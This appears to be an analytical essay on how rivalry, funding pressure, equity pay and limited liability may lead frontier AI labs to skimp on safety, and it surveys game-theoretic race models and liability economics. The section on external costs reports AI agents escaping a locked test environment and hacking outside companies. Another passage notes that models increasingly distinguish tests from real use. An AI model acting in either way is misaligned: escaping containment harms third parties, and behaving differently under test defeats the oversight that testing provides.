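# Competition, career incentives and funding as causes of risk-taking in frontier AI labs

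## Frontier labs, their incentives and the question of external costs

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In late 2026 the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all American or American-owned. They compete for customers, skilled staff and the money to buy computing power. Critics say this competition pushes them to take risks whose costs fall on other people.

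An external cost, or externality, is harm or a risk of harm that a decision imposes on people who took no part in it and are not compensated for bearing it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a real person without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore tend to take more risk than it would if it had to pay for all the harm, even if nobody in the company is reckless.

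### The labs and who pays for them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still a private company and is controlled by a non-profit foundation. Its money comes from subscriptions, sales to businesses and very large rounds of private investment. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that its chief executive has postponed a stock-market listing until 2027. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells mainly to businesses and has been publicly traded since November 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Google DeepMind and funds it largely from advertising and cloud computing. Meta is a listed company, but its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the vote. It funds its models from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according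 to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

These rivals also have financial ties to one another. Google and Amazon each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to the prospectus quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google and Musk can therefore benefit from Anthropic's success even as they compete with it.

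Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's commercial arm has the same legal form. Anthropic's stated purpose is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests this purpose could lead some investors to value the shares less highly. The legal duty allows directors to forgo profit but does not specify how much. As a further check, Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect four of the seven directors. However, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the shareholders' vote.

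### Safety effort and the documents that describe it

Safety effort is the time, staff and computing power a lab spends, or the revenue it forgoes, to make a model less likely to cause harm. Much of it goes into pre-release testing, in which the lab or an outside group checks a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The lab then publishes a system card (some labs say model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

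A safety framework is a lab's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's framework, as they summarised it in February 2026, had two levels. At the upper level, "Critical", the company was to halt further development until specified safeguards were in place. A framework may also contain a competitor clause, which lets the lab relax a requirement because rivals do not meet it. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether labs comply with their frameworks, and no standard audit.

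### Rivals, capital and staff

Three pressures could reduce safety effort. One is the release schedule of rivals. The clearest measure of how close the labs are is the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, seventeen models held the lead in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

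The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times and takes it as a sign of much fiercer competition. That is somewhat too strong, because Epoch counted models, not companies. Going by the dates in its table, three of the five longest leads after GPT-4's ended when one OpenAI model replaced another. Epoch also counts any increase in score, however small. GPT-5 Pro took over from GPT-5 in October 2025 with 150.5 points against 150.0, well within the margin of error. The scores are retrospective, and Epoch has since changed the method behind the index, as it announced in *Our latest work* in November 2026.

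The leading companies are close however one counts. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that beat OpenAI's best from December, and the two new models scored within a third of a point of each other. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chinese developers were further back. In the June data Alibaba's best model scored 153 and the leader 161. Seven extra weeks of testing would delay a lab near the top by about as long as the median leader stayed in front.

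This competition is a race only if coming first is worth so much more than coming second that each competitor has a reason to hurry. Leads that last seven weeks may be evidence against a race, because if customers can switch to a better model within two months, being first may be worth rather little. The argument that labs are racing therefore depends on a larger prize further ahead, usually AI systems that can do the work of improving AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets such self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and thinks the company is telling investors that it will lose to rivals if it does not get there. Given that belief, a small lead at the right moment could be worth a great deal.

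The second pressure is the need for capital. The most expensive training runs already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Commitments to buy computing power are far larger. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, against revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company's customers mostly pay by use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and it told investors that slower growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default. A lab in that position loses money by postponing a release even if it has no rivals.

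OpenAI still depends on private investors. In the autumn it was trying to close a round of about $30 billion before Anthropic's listing, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. By December it had cut the target to $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). This is good evidence that the labs compete for money, but no evidence that an investor asked for less testing.

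Staff incentives are the third source of risk-taking. Labs pay many employees partly in equity (shares or rights to shares in the company), and employees usually lose some of it if they leave before a set date. A researcher who argues for delaying a launch may be arguing against her own financial interests and those of everyone else in the meeting. Her professional standing also rises with the success of the models she has worked on. But equity can also make employees careful, because shares fall after a disaster and an employee who cannot sell for years has a reason to care about what happens after the launch.

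### From an incentive to an external cost

The critics' charge contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The incentive exists: someone at the lab stands to gain from taking more risk or spending less on safety.
2. The incentive changed a decision: without it, the lab would have acted differently.
3. The decision moved a cost or a risk onto outsiders, people who had no say and receive no compensation.

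There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, that labs have incentives to take risks, but this alone doesn't show that the incentives changed a lab's behavior or put outsiders at risk. Suppose a lab plans six weeks of testing, a rival announces a new model, and the lab releases its own after three weeks. The lab had an incentive to rush, but its testers may simply have finished early, in which case the announcement changed nothing. Or the lab may have cut the tests short, but the skipped tests would have found only a fault that annoys paying customers, who can complain, ask for a refund or leave. The full charge holds only if the lab skipped tests because of the rival and those tests would have lowered a risk to strangers, for instance by revealing that the model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

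It is hard to estimate how much risk a lab adds by releasing a model earlier because of a rival. Bengio and colleagues report that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If the tests are weak, three more weeks of them may add little safety. Developers also know what went wrong in development and what their internal tests found, but outsiders mostly do not. Outsiders can see a release date but rarely the date the lab would have chosen without a rival.

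An external cost also does not show that competition or funding pressure caused it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* summarises. Outsiders plainly bore a cost, but the break-in by itself does not show that a competitor or an investor had hurried OpenAI, since a monopolist could have built the same insecure test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident forced the company to pause training, a costly step to take while competition continued.

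### Four explanations

Many people who work in frontier AI labs believe that competition forces the labs to cut corners. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to back an international framework able to slow AI development. The signatories say that no single lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone risks falling behind. These employees are well placed to know, and they are criticising the business that pays them. But the argument also suits their employers, because it gives each lab an excuse to carry on, and OpenAI helped to shape the petition's wording.

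The mainstream statement of this view is the passage on market failures in the *International AI Safety Report*. Over 100 experts helped to prepare the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many such harms fall on third parties, so the price of developing a product leaves out part of its cost to society. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that spends heavily on reducing risk or delays a model for more tests may fall behind less cautious rivals and lose market share. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset may face the same trade-off. Liability law could in principle make the labs pay, but victims may struggle to trace a harm to a design choice, and developers, application builders and users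 share the responsibility.

In this argument, the gap between a lab's costs and society's would exist even with only one lab, and competition widens it. The wording is cautious throughout: companies "may" lack sufficient incentives, and firms "may" face a disadvantage. The passage gives no example of a lab that shortened its tests or of a release that harmed someone as a result. It supports the first of the three steps and gives reasons to expect the other two.

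Others hold that competition rewards safety. Businesses do not want a model that leaks their data or wrecks their systems, so a lab with a good record should attract their business. inter.capital, an investment blog, credits Anthropic's legal form, its trust and its published safety research with helping it sell to regulated industries, but the blog is a weak source with an interest in the company's prospects. Anthropic has told investors that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results. That is better evidence, although companies list every risk they can think of in such filings. The argument is sound for harms that customers notice and suffer, but it is much less obvious that a bank will pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

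Some people put more weight on what lab leaders believe than on what they stand to earn. On this account, a founder who thinks that powerful AI will cure diseases, and that it is coming whatever he does, will hurry even if nobody pays him to, because delay would let more people die and leave the field to less careful people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed something close to the first of these beliefs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, in a message on the day of the listing, he spoke of his father, who died of a disease that later became curable, and of how AI could speed up medicine. In the same message he promised to take as long as necessary over safety: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Strong beliefs can evidently support both haste and caution, and a message to new shareholders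 is weak evidence of which will prevail.

The last explanation is that people who find the risk intolerable do not apply or they leave, so those who stay and rise to senior posts are the ones who can live with it. The lab would then take risks even if it paid its staff a flat salary, and its staff would see those decisions as ordinary good judgement. The 1,200 signatures show that this selection is far from complete, since many who accepted the job want a slower pace. But they are little evidence of what the handful of people who decide on a release think.

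The four explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if a lab's rivals disappeared. If competition causes the haste, the lab should slow down. If competition rewards safety, the lab might become more careless, because it could no longer lose customers to a safer competitor. If belief or self-selection is the main cause, not much should change. The closest real case is the year in which GPT-4 led Epoch's index, but it is an imperfect one because OpenAI knew that others were trying to catch up.

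## Mathematical models of races between labs

Economists can't remove a lab's rivals to see whether it slows down, but they can model what would happen. They treat each lab as a player that has a set of choices and receives a payoff for each outcome. Then they look for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In each of the race models below, labs rush under some conditions. The models differ on what causes this and on whether it helps if labs know how far their rivals have got.

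### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) describes the simplest version of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

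A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − D at best. If it doesn't overtake, the leader wins and the second team expects s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − D is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as D/e without being overtaken, and if its lead is at least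 e it can be completely safe.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity (e) is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The second team could overtake only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain, and it regards that as no better than losing. Halving e to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. The second team could now win with a safety level of 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2, but it gets the same payoff by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5).

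More teams make this worse because the top two tend to be closer together. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. If the maximum is 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
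| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The table also shows why Armstrong and colleagues consider information dangerous. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's take every precaution, because a small cut in safety barely improves a team's chance of winning and adds risk whenever it would have won anyway. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose by taking risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

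Neither effect always holds. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams lowers the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to win against a large field. When the maximum capability is 10 instead of 2, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

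The result depends mainly on the assumption that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, which does not hold for an ordinary release. If D were the few points that separate OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on Epoch AI's index, the formula would predict almost no precautions, but the labs do test their models. The formula may fit a later, more decisive stage, if there is one.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, describe a less deliberate way to neglect safety. In their model, firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

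They also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some lab heads warn about the technology while investing billions in it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

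In this model, more money per firm always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago News, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can pay for both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore increase risk in a concentrated industry. The finding on fragmentation depends on the assumption that total resources are fixed. In reality they have grown quickly, and a new lab may bring in money that would otherwise have been spent outside AI, adding to total spending on both speed and safety.

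### Firms that can watch and respond

In Armstrong's model the teams choose once, but real labs can change course from week to week and can see some of what the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each set their speed of development at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed).

They add a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness. The threshold rises at a constant rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed and which the firms cannot influence. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard, which can rise with the firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

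Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh then compare two strategies:

- **Racing** means developing at full speed whatever happens.
- **Pacing** depends on where the firms stand. Two firms level with each other and with the threshold advance only as fast as it does. If they have gone a little above it, they pause until it catches up. A firm that is behind always runs at full speed, while the leader may pause to let it catch up. If the threshold is very far behind, waiting costs too much and even this strategy has the firms race.

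Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace, which outweighs the danger only if the hazard is smaller than this difference. If one firm slows down while the other carries on, it gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. These two quantities divide possible hazards into three ranges. Where the hazard rises during a race, Fudenberg and Koh substitute the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

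Take g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, values that they use in one of their examples. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 1.0:

- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Either firm would do better by breaking away.
- Between 0.5 and 1.0, both are equilibria. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to pace, and race if it expects the other to race.
- Above 1.0, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader gains by moving with the threshold for a while, because the safety is worth more than the part of its lead that it loses.

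In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect. With a hazard of 0.9 and the example's discount rate of 3, each firm is worth 0.40 times its current rate of profit if both pace, and 0.34 times if both race. Both would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up slightly worse off than if it had never slowed.

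Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain. But if the hazard rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

A "low" hazard here is low only relative to profits. If the example's unit of time were a year, a hazard of 0.5 would mean a 39% chance of disaster within a year, and firms would still earn more by racing at any hazard below 0.5. The parameters are illustrative (no real company discounts its profits at 300% a year), but in general a firm compares the hazard with its own profit growth and ignores what a disaster would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would race in fewer cases if they counted some of society's losses.

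### Where the prisoner's dilemma misleads

The LessWrong forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* sums up the usual defence of racing as the claim that if we do not build it, they will. If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the others do, and only an outside authority can stop them.

The example above shows how far the description is right. Suppose that each firm had to choose once, for all time, between racing and moving with the threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's payoff formula gives a firm the following, as multiples of its current rate of profit:

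| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Firm races | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both get 0.34 if they race and 0.40 if they both keep to the slower pace. A firm that races gets 0.42 only if its rival never responds. If the rival notices at once and starts racing too, the firm gets 0.34, less than if it had kept to the slower pace. The threat of a race is then enough to stop either firm from starting one, even without a regulator or goodwill.

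For this to work, the firms have to see each other's progress, but labs use their most advanced models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead that lasts even after its rival responds. In the example, cheating is worth 0.34 if the rival finds out immediately and approaches 0.42 as the lag grows. Once the lag exceeds about 0.6 units of time, cheating is worth more than the 0.40 from honest pacing, and the firms cannot sustain pacing. If the hazard is above the upper boundary, they can sustain it however long the lag is. If it is below the lower boundary, they cannot sustain it even when they see each other's progress immediately.

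Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Armstrong and colleagues seem to recommend the reverse. In their model, a team that finds a rival close behind can only cut its precautions, whereas a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also punish a rival for speeding up. Real labs do react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide, at least where the labs have some agreement or understanding to enforce. Without one, news of a rival's progress may simply alarm them.

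The prisoner's dilemma also fails to describe the low range of hazards, for a different reason. In that range, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both pace, so the race can be a mistake only from the point of view of people outside the firms.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs assumed by supporters of racing, under which racing is the best choice for both sides. It argues that racing is not in a player's own interest, because racing raises various risks for the side that does it and makes the opponent more likely to race as well, while the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters think. The argument is persuasive if one accepts that haste adds a lot of danger, which many supporters of racing doubt.

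*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* suggests that a sufficiently terrible risk would stop the race by itself, since racing is no longer an equilibrium above the upper boundary. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In that model, the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a player decides when to deploy, so the size of the catastrophe deters nobody. I think the difference depends on whether a player's own restraint makes a disaster less likely. A leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model lowers the hazard by pausing, because the danger depends on the most advanced system. A lab that believes a rival will build the same dangerous system a month later doesn't have that reason to wait.

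### How much of the haste comes from the prize

A lab might hurry because it wants to win, or because most of the damage from an accident would fall on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the two effects separately. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. It devotes a fixed 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

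In this model, delay makes each later stage less dangerous because knowledge about safety builds up over time, but it also exposes the labs for longer to the systems they already have. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. If no catastrophe occurs, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning it.

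Gan then calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for the labs to accept it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three labs and maximises their joint value, the reduction must be at least 0.25 percentage points to make up for receiving profits a month later. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, because the rest falls on its rivals, and this raises the threshold to 0.75 points. The chance of beating the others to the prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3. A racing lab therefore refuses many delays that the three labs would accept under the common rule.

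| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard responds more strongly to every reward for speed. How much of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule is due to the prize therefore depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it creates and then removes the prize, the prize accounts for 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%.

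Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the number of labs and a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict regulation. The 69 months is the model's own result, and it depends on the labs almost stopping capability research for nearly six years while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan leaves income from customers out of the labs' payoffs, so the slowdown costs them less than it would cost a company with large fixed computing bills.

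Gan also infers the strength of the contest rather than measuring it. The paper assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, calculates what incentive would justify this, and attributes to the prize whatever the other two motives cannot explain. In the model, if the contest were half as strong, the labs would devote 8% of their computing power to capability research, takeoff would last 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were twice as strong, they would devote 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%.

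The answer also depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the prize explains 44% of the gap on average, and the uncounted hazard explains more. Below about 12%, impatience and the uncounted hazard alone would push the labs past the assumed speed, so no prize is needed to explain it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10%. Estimates for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these, but a reader who agrees with the typical researcher could accept the whole model and still conclude that competition for the prize explains very little.

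If one lab in the model cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the industry achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. Whether rivals slow down at all after one lab holds back slightly depends on the size of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model a credible commitment by one firm leads its competitors to slow down.

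Requiring more safety work can also make labs race harder, which offsets part of the benefit. In Gan's model, making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits, to have little effect on speed. The only alternative to a common rule that works in the model is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately, so that none can get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publication would also help foreign rivals, whom Gan does not model.

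### Harms that customers notice

All these models concern catastrophes. Most of the harm that AI does today is smaller, such as bad advice or abusive language from a company's chatbot, and here competition can improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several firms that build it into their services, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers.

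The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safe, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add their own safety training, which helps only themselves, and then they compete for customers. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Only the firms pay for accidents, because Tsoy assumes that the provider is not liable and that its reputation does not suffer.

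A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its competitors. Firms that coordinated to maximise the industry's profits would count their rivals' losses against that gain, so they would generally spend less on safety than competing firms do. Under Tsoy's formulas, if two firms sell moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), each firm's incentive to cut accident costs is a third larger than it would be if they coordinated. With five firms, it is 2.3 times as large.

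More competition does not always bring more safety, because it also reduces each firm's sales, and with them the benefit of preventing accidents. With two firms, spending on safety falls as their services become more alike, until the similarity reaches about two thirds, and then rises. Even when the services are identical, spending remains below the level for two firms that do not compete.

Safety spending by the provider should do the most good because it benefits every client at once, but the provider has to bargain for its reward and receives only part of the value it creates. Suppose that it has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and produces safety data that transfers to its clients' tasks with an exponent of one half. If the clients also do some safety training of their own, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Together the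 clients would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately and none wants to pay for a benefit that its competitors will share.

This is a more precise version of the claim that competition rewards safety, and it covers a narrower set of harms. Accidents that cost the client money push the lab toward safety only by affecting the fee it receives. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the main model has only one provider, so it doesn't include a race between labs. The firms in the model also ignore harm to third parties unless a regulator or court makes one of them pay for it.

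### From the models to the labs

In these models, sensible people who want to avoid a disaster can still make one more likely. Racing is to a lab's advantage when finishing first is worth much more than finishing second and precautions take a lot of time. The advantage is greater if rivals would not match the lab's restraint, or could hide their failure to match it. None of these papers measures whether the labs meet these conditions.

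Researchers could estimate some of the quantities in these models, such as the value of a short lead (from customers' behaviour after a rival's release) and the number of days a particular test added (from a lab's records). The value of being first to build AI that improves itself is much harder to estimate, because nobody has built it yet. Labs' behaviour depends on how large they believe the prize and the hazard to be, and those beliefs may be wrong.

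It is difficult to infer a lab's motives from its speed, because a lab that wants to beat its rivals and a lab that thinks the danger is small may choose the same pace. In Gan's calibration, the same assumed speed implies a powerful contest if the chance of catastrophe is 75% and no contest if it is 10%. To distinguish the two motives, one would need to see a lab change its plans when a rival's position changed but the lab's own view of the danger did not.

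None of these models includes the public as a player. Gan's "hazard externality" is the harm that labs do to one another's business, and even the common rule maximises only the labs' joint value. Including the public could justify a slower pace than that rule sets, because of the public's losses from a catastrophe, or a faster one, because of its benefits from better AI. An agreement among the labs could correct the haste they impose on each other, but if the hazard is in Fudenberg and Koh's low range, the labs would have no reason to want one, however much risk their race created for everyone else.

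## How pay, investor returns and limited liability can reward risk: the economic theory

The race models treat each lab as a single player with a single payoff. In a real company, shareholders, founders, lenders and staff gain and lose different amounts from the same decision. Some of them can profit from a dangerous release even if the company has no rivals.

Suppose a company has finished a new model. If it delays the release, the company is worth $100 million. If it releases the model now, it is worth $130 million, but there is a 10% chance that the model does $1 billion of harm to outsiders and a court orders the company to pay for it.

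Counting everyone's gains and losses, release is worth 30 (130 minus an expected harm of 100), so delay is much better. But the shareholders have a 90% chance of owning a company worth 130 and a 10% chance of owning a bankrupt one, so release is worth 117 to them, against 100 for delay. The difference between 117 and 30 is the victims' expected uncompensated loss. If the accident happens, they can recover only the company's 130, leaving 870 uncompensated, and a 10% chance of that gives an expected loss of 87.

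The shareholders would favour release as long as the chance of an accident was below 23%. If they had to count all the harm, their limit would be 3%.

### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, whatever harm the company does. In a classic paper on conflicts between a company's owners, managers and lenders, Jensen and Meckling (1976) point out that without this rule each shareholder would have to keep track of the company's debts and the other shareholders' wealth. It can be cheaper for lenders to carry the risk in return for higher interest. But limited liability only moves the risk, and some of it falls on accident victims, who, unlike lenders, receive no interest for carrying it.

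Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) models how much care such a person or company takes. An injurer chooses a level of care, x, measured by its cost. An accident does harm h and happens with probability p(x), which falls as care rises. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer whose assets, y, are smaller than h can lose only y. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x)y, so it takes too little care. If its assets are small enough, it takes none.

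A firm with limited assets may also take up an activity that it should have avoided. In Shavell's hypothetical example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only $100 million.

In the example, a test that ruled out the accident would prevent 100 of expected harm. The risk costs the shareholders only 13, so they would pay at most that much for the test.

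Shavell finds the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where a company pays for harm only if it took too little care, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose that a cheaper test would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, and that a court would accept the test as adequate care. Shareholders would pay up to about 7 for the test under strict liability, but up to 13 under negligence, because running it would free them from all liability. Shavell's result assumes that courts know what adequate care is, which is hard to judge for a new technology.

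Insurance could restore the incentive, but the company has little reason to buy it. Full cover would cost 100 at a fair price, and 87 of that would pay for losses the shareholders would not otherwise bear. If a regulator required full cover, release would leave the company with only 30, and the shareholders would choose delay.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory liability insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a company is. When they can't, they have to charge careful and careless companies the same premium, and companies may take less care than they would without insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes caused by frontier models, as in the nuclear industry. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.

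How far this applies depends on how rich the company is. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to sellers of AI legal help, many of them young firms with little money. Anthropic, which the stock market valued at about $2 trillion when it listed, could pay for almost any ordinary accident, but probably not for a pandemic. Its market value also isn't cash, and much of it might vanish on the news of the disaster that caused the claims.

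### Gambles with other people's money

Jensen and Meckling describe a similar temptation, called risk-shifting, for owners who borrow. They argue that nobody would lend $100 million to an entrepreneur who had put in only $10,000. He would be tempted to try a long shot, because he would keep most of the winnings and the lenders would bear most of the losses.

Suppose a company owes its lenders 80 and can choose between two projects. One pays 100 for certain. The other pays either 150 or 30 with equal probability, an average of 90. The safe project leaves the owner 20. The gamble leaves him 70 or nothing, an average of 35, so he prefers it even though it is worth less in total. The lenders get 55 on average instead of 80. Of the 25 they lose, the owner gains 15 and the other 10 is wasted.

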